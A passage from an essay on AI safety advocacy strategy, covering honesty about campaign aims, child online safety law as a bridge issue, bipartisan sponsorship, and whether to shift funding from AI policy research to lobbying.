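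Advocates also should not hide their main concern behind a more popular one. NBC's truck report suffered because its producers had concealed something, and a safety group would suffer in the same way if it campaigned about AI's water use while privately caring only about human extinction. A group can campaign honestly on both issues if it tells its allies that it is doing so.

Child safety may be the best way to connect the two concerns. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023, which made platforms responsible for a wide range of harms, and in 2026 the government said it would tighten the act to cover AI chatbots. So a law that began with one kind of harm can grow to cover others. But the act deals with what products show to users, and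 extending it to how companies train their models would be a much bigger step.

### Sponsors from both parties, and money for lobbyists

Some people who have lobbied Congress on AI safety advise others to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, hire staff from both, and drop comparisons with climate change and COVID-19. They think a few hours of training is enough to teach most advocates to avoid partisan language. As a warning, they cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which had only one party behind it and was soon revoked. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, since President Trump revoked many of Biden's orders regardless of their subject.

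In the older cases, support from both parties helped to pass laws but didn't guarantee that they would last. Congress passed the drug law of 1962 and the car safety law of 1966 with no votes against the final text. But the short-lived Medicare expansion also had support from both parties, and the Affordable Care Act has survived without it. The research on party cues gives a better reason to seek support from both parties. AI hasn't yet split the public by party, and avoiding a split should be easier than repairing one. Having a sponsor from each party doesn't guarantee that both will support a bill, however. The Great American AI Act had such sponsors, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

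The same lobbyists want donors to move money from research to advocacy. By one estimate, about three people research American AI policy for each person who tries to get policies adopted. The lobbyists argue that advocates already know enough to justify modest rules, such as requiring a second opinion before a company releases a billion-dollar model, and that waiting won't make the technology easier to regulate.

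Spending on advocates has a decent record where there would otherwise be none. Samuels and Glantz found that tobacco companies did best where health charities stayed out of the fight, and GASP achieved a good deal on a tiny budget. Outspending the other side doesn't guarantee a win, as Alex Bores's defeat showed, and hiring the first few lobbyists probably helps far more than adding to a large team.

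Funding AI safety advocacy with money taken from research is risky. The car safety law of 1966 depended on years of crash research. Advocates can lobby now for incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers, since officials know how to write those rules. But nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model is safe to release, so advocates can't lobby for a law that requires one.
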